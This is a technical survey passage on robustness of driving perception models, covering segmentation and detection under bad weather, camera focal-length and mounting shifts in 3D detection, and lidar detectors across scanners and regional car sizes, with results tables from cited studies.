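Domain adaptation to ACDC has improved a lot since most of the 2021 methods failed to beat plain training. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HeuSCM, which trains on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images and learns which classes to copy from the Cityscapes images into the ACDC images at each stage of training. With the older DeepLab-v2 network, it scores 58.7 mIoU on the ACDC test set, compared with 38.0 for the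 same network trained only on Cityscapes.

The score still depends heavily on the network. The same method scores 65.7 with DAFormer and 72.9 with HRDA. With HRDA on ACDC's validation images, the new parts of HeuSCM add only 1.6 points to the adaptation method it builds on.

Li and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of a regulariser in real bad weather. Their method, ICM, copies patches that are easy for the model over hard patches of the same class in the same image. The model is then trained to predict the original labels, and a consistency loss keeps its predictions for the altered image close to those for the original. They kept the network and the data fixed and repeated each setting three times.

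| Training | ACDC validation mIoU | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without mixing | 62.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixing with consistency loss only | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixing with label loss only | 64.3 | 1.1 |
| Mixing with both losses | 64.5 | 0.7 |
| Both losses, on Cityscapes images only | 63.0 | 0.9 |

The full method gained 1.9 points, and the label loss alone achieved almost all of that gain. When the researchers mixed patches only in Cityscapes images, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. A team with no bad-weather images could use only that version, so it can expect little from this regulariser.

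The researchers also used ACDC validation images to tune settings, so the 1.9 points may be a slight overestimate. On a different baseline with an older transformer backbone, ICM raised the validation score from 65.0 to 66.5. With DINOv3, a newer foundation model, ICM scored 75.7 on the ACDC test set. The gains came mainly in fog and snow, and the researchers suspect the method works less well on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

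### From clear days to bad weather in detection

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. They scored each detector by its average precision (AP), averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as IoU, exceeded 0.5.

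| Detector | Clear, BDD100K | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| DETR | 27.9 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

The researchers attribute the drops entirely to the environment, but the country and the camera also change. Four of the five detectors score about as well or better in fog than on clear days, probably because ACDC's fog scenes are easier in other ways. Testing on ACDC's matching clear images would have separated the effect of weather from these other differences. The rain set has 1,661 images, but ACDC contains only about 1,000 in rain, so the set may include images from other conditions.

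The night result depends heavily on two rare classes, because each of the four classes counts for a quarter of the score and the night set contains 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 829 people and 2,000 cars. All three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, the drop from clear days to night is 54 per cent over all four classes but 27 per cent over cars and people. The smaller drop is still serious. At the confidence threshold used, YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the labelled people on clear days and 36 per cent at night.

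Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the share of their clear-day score they keep in bad weather. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80 per cent, ahead of YOLO11m with 75 per cent, but YOLO11m has the higher AP in all four conditions. The detector that finds more objects is the better choice for a vehicle, even if its score drops more in bad weather.

The study did not vary any regulariser, and it trained every detector once, at a learning rate of 0.001. That is ten times the rate originally used to train DETR, and DETR's low score even on clear days suggests the rate did not suit it. Its poor robustness here therefore isn't good evidence against transformer detectors in general.

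In the calibration results, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 0.03 for the YOLO models in all conditions, but for DETR it rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. A small average gap can hide overconfidence, because the measure weights each group of boxes by its size. Suppose a detector returns 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1 per cent are right, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, of which 60 per cent are right. The overall gap is only 0.02, although confidence is 0.2 too high for the 100 boxes that matter. The calculation also leaves out objects that have no box.

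### Recent detection methods

Most detection research on this problem uses the Diverse Weather Dataset, which has clear daytime images for training and four changed conditions for testing. Some of its rain and fog is artificial, so results on it are only partial evidence of performance in real weather. The table shows AP from *GIFT*. The last four rows use the same DINOv2 backbone and transformer detector and differ only in the method used to fine-tune the backbone.

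| Model | Day, fog | Dusk, rain | Night, rain | Night, clear | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, older backbone | 33.5 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 | 27.9 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 53.5 | 60.8 | 42.6 | 59.5 | 54.1 |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 54.5 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
| DINOv2 with Rein | 55.0 | 62.4 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| DINOv2 with GIFT | 58.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 63.3 | 59.4 |

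GIFT limits how fine-tuning can change the backbone. It multiplies a frozen weight matrix by several reflections, which are matrices of the form I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a learned unit vector. Reflections preserve the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Learned scaling factors then loosen this restriction. Reflections alone raised the average from 54.1 to 58.6, and scaling added another 0.8.

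This is a fair test of one regulariser, and a gain of 5.3 points is large, but it is only a fifth of the 26.2-point difference between the first two rows, where both the backbone and the detector changed. The gain may also be somewhat inflated. The paper states that it used no target data, but it describes choosing the number of reflections and the number of trained blocks from scores on the four test conditions.

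On the synthetic Cityscapes corruptions, *GIFT* raised average AP from 29.3 for the frozen backbone to 43.5. It raised AP on clean images by more, from 44.0 to 62.7. Most of the improvement on corrupted images seems to come from a better detector overall, since average AP on those images rose only from 67 to 69 per cent of the clean score.

Other recent methods report gains of very different sizes on clear-day training:

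- *FOUND* (2025) gained 2.1 points in night rain, 2.2 on clear nights and 3.1 in dusk rain, but nothing in fog.
- *CD-FKD* (2026) averaged 38.3 over the four changed conditions, 11.1 points above a plain Faster R-CNN.
- *RT-SDGOD* (2026), which concerns real-time detectors, gained 5.5 points over its baseline in night rain and 1.6 on clear nights.
- *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reached 28.1 in night rain, compared with 24.5 for an earlier method.

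These methods each change several parts of training, so their gains can't be attributed to a single regulariser. Stronger baselines also leave less room for improvement, and much of a reported gain can come from the backbone. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that its method, Cauvis, improves on an earlier method by 249 per cent in night rain. In the *GIFT* comparison, Cauvis scores 47.6 and the earlier method 19.2, an increase of about 148 per cent. Cauvis uses DINOv2 as its backbone, and a frozen DINOv2 scores 42.6 by itself.

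### Clean accuracy and robustness

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests whether models that do well on clean images also do well on corrupted ones. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and measures robustness as a model's worst score over all corruptions at medium strength. The main results are for ADE20K and COCO, which are collections of everyday scenes rather than driving scenes.

For detectors, clean accuracy correlated strongly with this worst score. The paper's summary also describes the correlation as strong for segmentation, but its detailed discussion reports only some correlation, with exceptions such as DeepLabV3, which had poor robustness. Accuracy on clean images has risen faster over the years than robustness. Transformer backbones were more robust than most convolutional ones, although the convolutional ConvNeXt-B came close to them in detection. The number of parameters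 mattered only moderately.

Clean scores are therefore a reasonable way to shortlist detectors, but they can't replace a test in bad weather. These models differ in architecture, pretraining and training recipe, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of a regulariser. In the ReVT ablation, stronger augmentation moved the two scores in opposite directions.

### The UG2+ recipe study

In a 2026 challenge at the UG2+ workshop, Xu and colleagues varied individual parts of a training recipe for bad weather. The challenge has 513 training scenes and 38 test scenes from fixed outdoor cameras in seven places, including Norway, Japan and Singapore. The images show blur, darkness, snow, haze or glare, and the training scenes also come with clean images. Models assign ten classes.

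The researchers held back 103 scenes for validation. On these scenes, SegFormer-B5, with 82 million parameters, scored 65.7 mIoU, and their own 31-million-parameter model, based on SegMAN-S, scored 66.4. On the test scenes, SegFormer-B5 fell to 49.9 and their model to 59.9.

The comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the recipe matters more than model size, because the architecture also changes and only these two models have published test scores. Their ablation is more informative because each row after the third adds one change to the row above.

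| Training | Validation mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 59.3 |
| Bad-weather images only | 61.2 |
| Both, in equal shares | 62.9 |
| Start from a model pretrained on ADE20K | 65.0 |
| Draw every scene equally often | 65.7 |
| Simulated weather on half of the clean images | 66.4 |

Applying simulated weather to every clean image lowered the score to 64.5, which is 1.2 points worse than using none. Xu and colleagues suggest that too much simulation makes the training images less like real bad-weather ones. In the best recipe, only about a quarter of all training images carry simulated weather, because half are real bad-weather images and the simulation is applied only to clean ones.

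Consistency losses that pushed the model towards the same features for the clean and bad-weather images of a scene always did worse than ordinary training. This is discouraging, because real pairs of images of the same view should suit such losses well. Cleaning up the image before segmentation also lowered the score, and so did three changes to the decoder, by 0.5 to 3.0 points.

Simulated weather may not have caused the 0.7-point gain. In another table, the paper attributes the same rise from 65.7 to 66.4, and the earlier rise from 62.9 to 65.7, to small modules added to the backbone. The versions with 65.7 and 66.4 in that table both scored 59.9 on the test, so the last gain did not carry over to new scenes. All the recipe ablations use validation data, and the paper does not report variation between seeds. The researchers also matched the mix of simulated weather to how often each type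 occurs in the test set, which a team preparing for unknown weather could not do.

The test also differs from driving in that the model averages its predictions for each scene over several images taken in different weather. A fixed camera can collect such images, but a moving car has to interpret a street in the current weather, so these scores are probably higher than the same model would get from one image.

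### Regularisers, data and pretraining compared

The table lists these effects and two from earlier sections. The tests and scores differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change | Test | Gain in points | Changed by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated weather on half of the clean images | UG2+ validation | 0.7 | Unclear, because of the added modules |
| Mixing patches within a class (ICM) | ACDC validation | 1.9 | Yes |
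| GIFT instead of a frozen backbone | Clear days to four conditions | 5.3 | Yes |
| Weight averaging and stronger augmentation (ReVT) | GTA5 to ACDC | 7.0 | No, both together |
| Adding labelled bad-weather images | UG2+ validation | 3.6 | Yes |
| Pretraining on ADE20K | UG2+ validation | 2.1 | Unclear, because of the added modules |
| Unlabelled ACDC images with HeuSCM | ACDC test, DeepLab-v2 | 20.7 | No, data and method together |
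| DINOv2 instead of ImageNet pretraining | BRAVO, changed conditions | 21.6 | Yes |

Training on labelled bad-weather images helped about as much as a good regulariser. The benefit might be larger with a bigger dataset than UG2+, but on BDD100K, matching the training images to the time of day of the test images also gained only 1.7 AP. Labelled bad-weather images may be more useful for testing than for training.

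Replacing an older backbone improves results much more than any regulariser in the table. If the vehicle can run a foundation model, the team should switch to one before tuning regularisers for weather. The team should then record unlabelled drives at night and in rain, because current adaptation methods can use them and they cost far less than labelled images.

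## Testing camera models in new places and with new cameras

When a carmaker uses a perception model in a new country or on a new vehicle, the streets may contain things the model has never seen, or the camera may record familiar things at an unfamiliar size or angle. Regularisers can help with unfamiliar streets, but most cannot correct errors in geometry, which are often the larger problem in 3D detection.

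### What belongs to the place and what to the camera

A new place changes the scene itself, including the road layout, signs, vehicles, people's clothing and how often each class appears.

A new camera produces a different image of the same scene. A longer lens enlarges objects and narrows the field of view. A higher mounting point moves the spot where a car touches the road further down the image. Different exposure and colour processing change brightness and tint. Colour jitter can imitate the changes in brightness and tint, but not those in size and position.

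Datasets have different labelling rules. The Indian Driving Dataset (IDD) has a class for auto-rickshaws but Cityscapes does not, so a model trained on Cityscapes cannot label one correctly. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (Humblot-Renaux, Marchegiani and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by mapping the classes of 11 datasets to three levels of driveability.

Most pairs of datasets differ in place, camera and labels all at once, because each group records with its own cars in its own cities. The table shows the front cameras of four 3D detection datasets, as listed in *MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026).

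| Dataset | Country | Image size | Focal length in pixels | Horizontal field of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | USA and Singapore | 1600 × 900 | 1,266 | 70° |
| Waymo | USA | 1920 × 1280 | 2,059 | 50° |
| Lyft | USA | 1224 × 1024 | 844 | 70° |
| ONCE | China | 1920 × 1020 | 960 | 90° |

The segmentation datasets mix place and camera in the same way, but two kinds of test separate them better. The nuScenes cars carried the same sensor layout in Boston and Singapore, so a test between the two cities mostly isolates place. In a simulator, researchers can move the camera and leave everything else unchanged. They rely on simulators for this because, as *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) points out, no public real dataset has large differences in camera position.

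### Segmentation from one region to another

Hümmer and colleagues trained their VLTSeg model on each of four real datasets in turn. The table gives mIoU.

| Trained on | Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 85.0 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| BDD100K | 7,000 | 78.9 | 72.5 | 75.9 |
| Mapillary | 18,000 | 81.6 | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| ACDC | 1,600 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 74.1 |

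The Cityscapes model loses 19.0 points on the American BDD100K images and 7.8 on the worldwide Mapillary images. Most of the BDD100K drop comes from the test being harder, since even the model trained on BDD100K reaches only 72.5 there. Compared with a model trained on the matching dataset, the Cityscapes model is about equally far behind on both, by 6.5 points on BDD100K and 6.6 on Mapillary. Some of that gap may reflect the smaller Cityscapes training set.

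The same effect distorts the summary measure that Hümmer and colleagues propose, which divides the average score on the unseen datasets by the score on the familiar one. The BDD100K model gets 104 per cent, although it scores lower than the matching model on every unseen dataset.

Pretraining again matters a lot. SegFormer, an older and smaller transformer, scores 80.8 on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes and 62.4 when trained on BDD100K. It loses 18.4 points, compared with 6.1 for VLTSeg. More elaborate methods have not clearly improved on simple fine-tuning. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* adds several modules to a related backbone and reports about the same score as VLTSeg, 76.7 mIoU, for a model trained on Cityscapes and tested on Mapillary.

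None of the studies cited here reports a score for training on Cityscapes and testing on IDD. This is a serious gap because IDD shows unstructured Indian traffic and rural roads, where a model trained on German cities would probably struggle most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used IDD, but as one of eight training datasets.

### New streets with the same cameras

Bird's-eye-view models turn camera images into a map seen from above. *HierDAMap* (2025) tests one across the two nuScenes cities, Boston and Singapore, with six map classes such as drivable area and walkway. The model scores 10.9 mIoU in Singapore when trained on Boston alone, and 11.9 in the reverse test. It scores 34.2 when trained on dry scenes and tested in rain.

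The paper gives no score for training and testing in the same city, so the exact drop in score is unknown. The rain test is only a rough reference, since dry and rainy drives may cover the same streets. The paper's adaptation method uses unlabelled images from the new city and raises the two scores to 17.5 and 16.6, still about half the rain score.

A camera model's accuracy can drop sharply in a new district. Poh and colleagues trained two versions of a camera-only planner that also predicts a map, one with the test streets and one without. The training data for both covered the same four cities. Leaving out the test streets lowered the map's IoU from 61.6 to 47.0 for roads, from 40.6 to 17.8 for walkways and from 25.3 to 9.2 for lane centre lines.

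The first model had partly memorised the map. Its IoU for roads was 59.4 where the ground was hidden or outside the camera images, close to its 63.4 on visible ground. The second model scored 39.6 on hidden ground. Splitting nuScenes geographically cut another model's mapping accuracy by 59 per cent.

*UniFusion* (2022) uses a harder split of nuScenes, with two Singapore districts for training and a third district plus Boston for validation. A team that plans to enter new cities should use this kind of split.

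### Why a new focal length biases distance

A camera has no direct measurement of distance, so a detector has to infer it, partly from how large an object appears. For an object of real height H at distance Z, the height in the image is h = fH/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Solving for distance gives

Z = fH/h

Suppose a detector learns distance only from the image height of cars, all 1.5 metres tall, seen through the nuScenes front camera.

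1. A car 30 metres away is 1,266 × 1.5/30, or 63 pixels, tall.
2. The detector learns the rule Z = 1,899/h. The constant is the focal length times the car's height, and nothing in the training data separates the two.
3. Through Waymo's longer lens, the same car at the same distance is 2,059 × 1.5/30, or 103 pixels, tall.
4. The detector therefore places it at 1,899/103, or 18.4 metres.

Every estimated distance is 61 per cent of its true value. The box is more than 11 metres out of place, so it counts as wrong even under the most lenient nuScenes limit, 4 metres.

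No weight penalty can fix this, because one constant cannot be right for two cameras. If the rule is Z = w/h, the training data pull w towards 1,899 and weight decay pulls it towards zero. The correct value for Waymo's camera is 3,089, so decay makes the error worse. For Lyft's shorter lens it is 1,266, so a decay strong enough to shrink w by a third would happen to correct the distances on Lyft but make those on nuScenes wrong. Weight averaging doesn't help either, because averaging several models with w = 1,899 gives the same model.

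Rescaling the image does work, because it multiplies both f and h by the same factor. Shrinking the Waymo image to 61 per cent makes the car 63 pixels tall again, though it loses some detail. Alternatively, the detector can predict Z/f, which equals H/h whatever the lens. Multiplying by the new camera's focal length then gives 2,059 × 1.5/103, or 30 metres.

A third option is to give the network the focal length as an input. This can work, but only if the focal length varies in training. If it is always 1,266, the rules Z = 1.5f/h and Z = 1,899/h fit the data equally well, so training does not favour the first, which is correct. Randomly resizing the training images varies the focal length, provided the input value is scaled to match.

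### 3D detection across datasets

In *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested these remedies on a detector that combines several cameras. CAM-Convs feeds camera parameters into the network. Their own method, DG-BEV, predicts distance in a form corrected for focal length and makes two other changes. The scores are AP for vehicles.

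| Training and test data | Standard detector | CAM-Convs | DG-BEV | Trained on the test dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 4.0 | 4.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 3.2 | 3.8 | 30.3 | 47.5 |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 11.2 | 14.5 | 28.7 | 60.2 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 |

When a model trained on nuScenes was tested on Waymo, correcting for focal length alone raised AP from 4.0 to 27.2, about nine tenths of DG-BEV's total gain. The correction did not lower AP on nuScenes. CAM-Convs hardly helped, perhaps because the training cameras varied too little for the network to learn from the extra input.

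Even DG-BEV reaches only 48 to 67 per cent of the AP of a detector trained on the test dataset. The remaining gap could come from the place, other camera differences or the labels, and these tests can't separate those causes.

Kotb and colleagues found the same weakness in newer detectors that use video from a single camera. StreamPETR scored 0.8 AP on Lyft when trained on Waymo, compared with 27.8 when trained on Lyft. Both datasets come from the United States, so a change of country is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Their own method, MAGneT-3D, scored 13.8 in the same Waymo-to-Lyft test. When trained on nuScenes, it averaged 12.3 AP on the three other datasets. The average was 8.9 when it predicted plain distance instead of distance divided by focal length.

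The field of view causes a separate error. StreamPETR starts its search from fixed 3D positions learned in training, which end up where the training objects were. In ONCE, objects spread over 92 degrees, but the detector trained on nuScenes placed its boxes within 73 degrees. MAGneT-3D derives its starting positions from each image, and its boxes covered 99 degrees.

### Moving the camera

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to change only the camera's height. A detector trained at car height scored 53.8 AP at that height, but 9.5 with the camera 0.70 metres lower and 7.2 with it 0.76 metres higher. Detectors trained at the lower and higher positions scored 71.0 and 62.3 there, so the new views are not harder in themselves.

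The main error is again in estimating distance. Objects further away usually appear higher in the image, and the detector uses this as a cue. Raising the camera moves all objects on the road down in the image, so the detector places them too close. The average error at the greater height was only 0.63 metres, but the test requires 70 per cent overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Giving the detector the true distances raised AP from 7.2 to 39.0, a larger gain than from correcting any other single property of the boxes.

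CHARM3R averages this learned distance with one calculated from the camera's height and the point where the object meets the road. In tests, the two estimates erred in opposite directions, and averaging them raised AP to 19.5 at the lower camera height and 27.3 at the higher one. The paper offers a proof that the calculated distance must err in this way, but the proof drops a term as large as one it keeps. On flat ground, the calculation is correct at any camera height if the contact point is exact, so the observed error more likely comes from misjudged contact points.

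Letting the network learn to weight the two estimates gave only 8.3 and 9.5 AP. The learned distance is the better estimate at the training height, so training gives it more weight, just as source validation can select the wrong setting. Adding each pixel's viewing direction as an input also helped little, giving 8.4 and 10.1 AP.

Klinghoffer and colleagues trained a bird's-eye-view model on real drives and tested it in a simulator with moved cameras. The table gives IoU in per cent for some of their tests. For the second column of scores, they gave the model the old camera position instead of the true one. For the third, they randomly rotated the stated camera position and the labels together during training, without changing the images. For the last, they re-rendered part of the training images from the new viewpoint.

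| Camera change | No remedy | Old position given | Rotated labels | Re-rendered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0 | 17.0 | 15.5 | – |
| Tilted by −10° | 1.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Tilted by +5° | 1.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| Shifted by 1.5 m in depth | 1.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| Raised by 0.8 m | 0.3 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 21.4 |

The model did far better when given a false camera position than when given the true one, so much of the collapse came from unfamiliar numbers in the camera input rather than from the images. A model with a camera input can do worse than one without if its training covers only one camera position.

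Re-rendering restored the score in every test, but the engineer has to know the new camera's position in advance. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because Klinghoffer and colleagues tried three proportions of re-rendered images and reported the best result for each camera. They also trained one model on the original view and three re-rendered ones. It averaged 17.8 on views it had not been trained on, so training on varied viewpoints may help even when the exact camera is unknown. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) supports this for planners. VR-Drive, which trains on re-rendered viewpoints, was the most robust to every camera change tested. It beat the paper's own method, which was trained without them.

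Milder augmentation needs tuning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warped the training images to imitate small random camera rotations, and tested several ranges of rotation. Sideways roll raised AP by 1.1 to 2.8 points at every range tested, on both Waymo and Lyft. Up-and-down pitch was less predictable. The smallest range helped on both datasets, but the second-smallest raised AP on Lyft from 24.2 to 29.3 and lowered it on Waymo from 27.2 to 25.9. The smallest range is therefore the safer choice without target data.

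### Weight decay, dropout and averaging under these shifts

None of these studies varies weight decay or the dropout rate. Kotb and colleagues train every detector with a weight decay of 0.01, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues keep dropout at 50 per cent. *HierDAMap* randomly drops bird's-eye-view features as one of several changes, so its gains between Boston and Singapore can't be attributed to dropout. The closest evidence on a weight penalty comes from Saito and colleagues, whose version of L2-SP clearly helped one backbone and made little difference to the other in transfer from Cityscapes to BDD100K.

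Hümmer and colleagues tested augmentation and weight averaging on models trained on synthetic images, so their results don't separate the effect of moving to real images from the effect of a new place and camera. For segmentation, random colour changes raised mIoU by 3.0 with an ImageNet backbone but lowered it by 0.7 with the stronger EVA-02-CLIP. ReVT weight averaging added only 0.3 with either backbone. For 2D detection with EVA-02-CLIP, the colour changes added 2.7 AP, while averaging reduced AP by 2.3. Neither method is therefore a safe default for a large pretrained backbone.

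An extra training task can also act as a regulariser. Poh and colleagues removed the map-prediction task from two planners and measured how much better each planner did when its training data included the test streets. Removing the task increased this advantage from 3.5 to 5.8 points for the camera-only planner, which suggests that learning to draw maps had helped it on new streets. The advantage hardly changed (5.6 and 5.5 points) for the other planner, which also uses lidar. Each result comes from a single seed.

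A team can separate the effect of a new place from that of a new camera by mounting the old and new cameras on one car and driving it in both a familiar city and a new one. Comparing the old camera's results between the two cities shows the effect of place, and comparing the two cameras' results in the familiar city shows the effect of the camera. For a 3D detector, the team should also plot predicted distance against true distance. If the predictions are wrong by the same factor at every range, the likely cause is the focal length, and the team should correct that before tuning any regulariser.

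## Testing lidar detectors across scanners, places and weather

A lidar measures distance directly, so a lidar detector avoids the errors that focal length causes in camera detectors. It can still fail when a new scanner has fewer beams, when cars in a new country are smaller, or when it snows. Imitating these changes during training sometimes works very well. In other cases the problem is a fixed box size or the detector's input, and correcting that helps more.

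### From points to boxes

Most lidar detectors divide the space around the vehicle into voxels, small boxes measuring, for example, 10 × 10 × 15 centimetres. They average the coordinates of the points in each voxel and skip empty voxels. A network then combines neighbouring voxels and flattens the result into a map seen from above.

At each position on this map, the detector places anchors, which are boxes of a fixed size, such as that of a typical car. For each anchor, the network predicts a confidence, a shift, a rotation and a change in size. For length, the usual formula is

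predicted length = anchor length × exp(t)

where t is an output of the network. Width and height work the same way. Many detectors then refine each box in a second stage. Detectors without anchors, such as CenterPoint, predict the size directly.

### Nine detectors on six dataset pairs

Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, ran the most systematic test of how such design choices affect robustness. The study covers nine detectors and six pairs of training and test data:

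- KITTI to copies of KITTI with 32 or 16 of the original 64 beams (two pairs)
- Waymo to KITTI, Waymo to nuScenes, and nuScenes to KITTI
- Waymo to rainy drives in Kirkland, near Seattle

Eskandar chose every checkpoint by its score on source validation data. The scores below are 3D AP unless stated otherwise. A predicted car box counts as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true box is at least 70 per cent. The threshold for pedestrians and cyclists is 50 per cent.

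Architecture made a fairly small difference among the better detectors. VOTR-TSD, which combines a transformer with features from individual points, had the best average for cars, at 41.3, compared with 38.9 for PV-RCNN, a widely used convolutional detector. For pedestrians, PV-RCNN was slightly ahead, at 30.1 to 29.6.

### Fewer beams

KITTI's scanner spreads 64 beams over 26.8 degrees. At 20 metres, neighbouring beams are about 15 centimetres apart, so 11 or 12 of them hit a 1.7-metre pedestrian. Using only every fourth beam widens the spacing to 59 centimetres, and about three beams hit the pedestrian.

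Eskandar tested several augmentations against this change. Beam removal deletes half the beams from 30 per cent of the training scans and three quarters of the beams from another 20 per cent. Object pasting, which is standard in lidar training, copies labelled objects from other training scans into the current one. Object thinning removes parts of objects or some of their points. The table gives results for PV-RCNN.

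| Training | 16 beams, car | 16 beams, pedestrian | nuScenes, car | nuScenes, pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 54.1 | 27.1 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| Object pasting | 57.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 5.3 |
| Pasting, with objects from another dataset | 55.9 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| Object thinning | 59.1 | 33.7 | 20.2 | 5.7 |
| Beam removal | 71.6 | 51.6 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 72.7 | 53.1 | 37.9 | 24.6 |

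On 16-beam test scans, training with beam removal closed about 94 per cent of the gap to a detector trained on 16-beam data. This is a best case, because the test scans were made by deleting three quarters of the beams from KITTI scans, the same way beam removal produces training scans.

The nuScenes columns show results from a more realistic test. The detector was trained on Waymo, whose beams point at different angles from those of nuScenes, and the place changed too. Beam removal closed only a fifth of the gap for cars and a quarter for pedestrians, but it was still the best augmentation for cars with all three detectors that Eskandar tested this way.

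Object pasting is not a safe default for a sparser scanner, whether the pasted objects come only from the source dataset or also from another. Pasting source objects roughly halved pedestrian AP with 16 beams, and Eskandar suspects that the detector overfits to their shapes. With 32 beams, pasting them lowered PV-RCNN's pedestrian AP from 54.0 to 47.8 but raised its cyclist AP from 50.3 to 60.5. Adding objects from another dataset reversed most of the losses for PV-RCNN, but with 16 beams it cut VOTR-TSD's car AP from 55.6 to 35.9.

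Voxel height also matters, because a sparse scan leaves many short voxels empty. Raising the height from 6.25 to 12.5 centimetres added 3 to 7 points of mean AP with 16 beams, while scores on full scans changed by 2 to 3 points.

Moving a detector to a denser scanner is much easier. When trained on 16-beam scans, all nine detectors scored higher on 64-beam scans than on 16-beam ones.

### Car sizes from place to place

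American cars are larger than German ones, and this alone can greatly lower a detector's 3D score. Suppose a German car measures 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56 metres, and the detector draws an American-sized box of 4.7 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres around the same centre. The volumes are 9.7 and 16.8 cubic metres, so the overlap is 58 per cent, and the box counts as wrong even though the detector has found the car.

Eskandar corrected this by resizing the anchors after training, without changing the network's weights. The table gives car AP before and after the change.

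| Detector | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes | nuScenes to KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 18.7 → 21.3 | 5.0 → 41.6 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 0.04 → 0.01 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 18.3 → 59.5 | 19.5 → 21.3 | 8.7 → 29.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 → 40.9 | 20.1 → 22.3 | 14.8 → 26.7 |
| VOTR-TSD | 14.5 → 52.6 | 21.7 → 23.7 | 24.8 → 35.0 |

Eskandar searched for the best anchor on the same labelled validation scans used for the scores, so the gains are target-selected results. But the search fits only three numbers, so there is little room for overfitting. In one search with SECOND, shortening the anchor raised AP from 11.1 to 24.6, narrowing it raised AP to 65.0, and lowering it raised AP to 68.2.

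The best anchor in that search was 3.6 × 1.3 × 1.5 metres, narrower than almost any real car. A narrow anchor worked best because the detector predicts a box's size by scaling the anchor. It was trained on Waymo with an anchor 1.6 metres wide, so it learned to multiply the anchor's width by 1.31 for a car 2.1 metres wide. If it still does so in Germany, it needs an anchor 1.22 metres wide to predict a box 1.6 metres wide.

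The correction also changes the detectors' ranking. SECOND and PointPillars, two of the simplest, scored best on KITTI afterwards. The uncorrected scores on this pair of datasets therefore largely measure how badly the box sizes fit, so they are a poor basis for choosing an architecture.

Training can also prepare a detector for objects of other sizes through random object scaling, which enlarges or shrinks the labelled objects and their boxes. The table gives car AP for detectors trained on Waymo.

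| Training | Waymo | KITTI | nuScenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SECOND | 57.4 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| SECOND, object scaling | 49.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| SECOND, three anchor sizes | 59.9 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| CenterPoint | 58.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| CenterPoint, object scaling | 53.3 | 34.5 | 16.6 |

Scaling improved results a lot on KITTI, where cars are much smaller than in Waymo, but worsened them on nuScenes, where cars are about as large as in Waymo. It also lowered scores on Waymo itself by 5 to 8 points. A team that knows typical car sizes in the new country can use them to decide whether to try scaling. CenterPoint's low score on KITTI shows that removing the anchors does not solve the problem, since a network can learn the source sizes without them.

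### Local shape instead of absolute position

Later work found a remedy that needs no target data. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, argue that detectors rely too heavily on the absolute coordinates of points. For each voxel, they replace these coordinates with the points' offsets from a local centre and their covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

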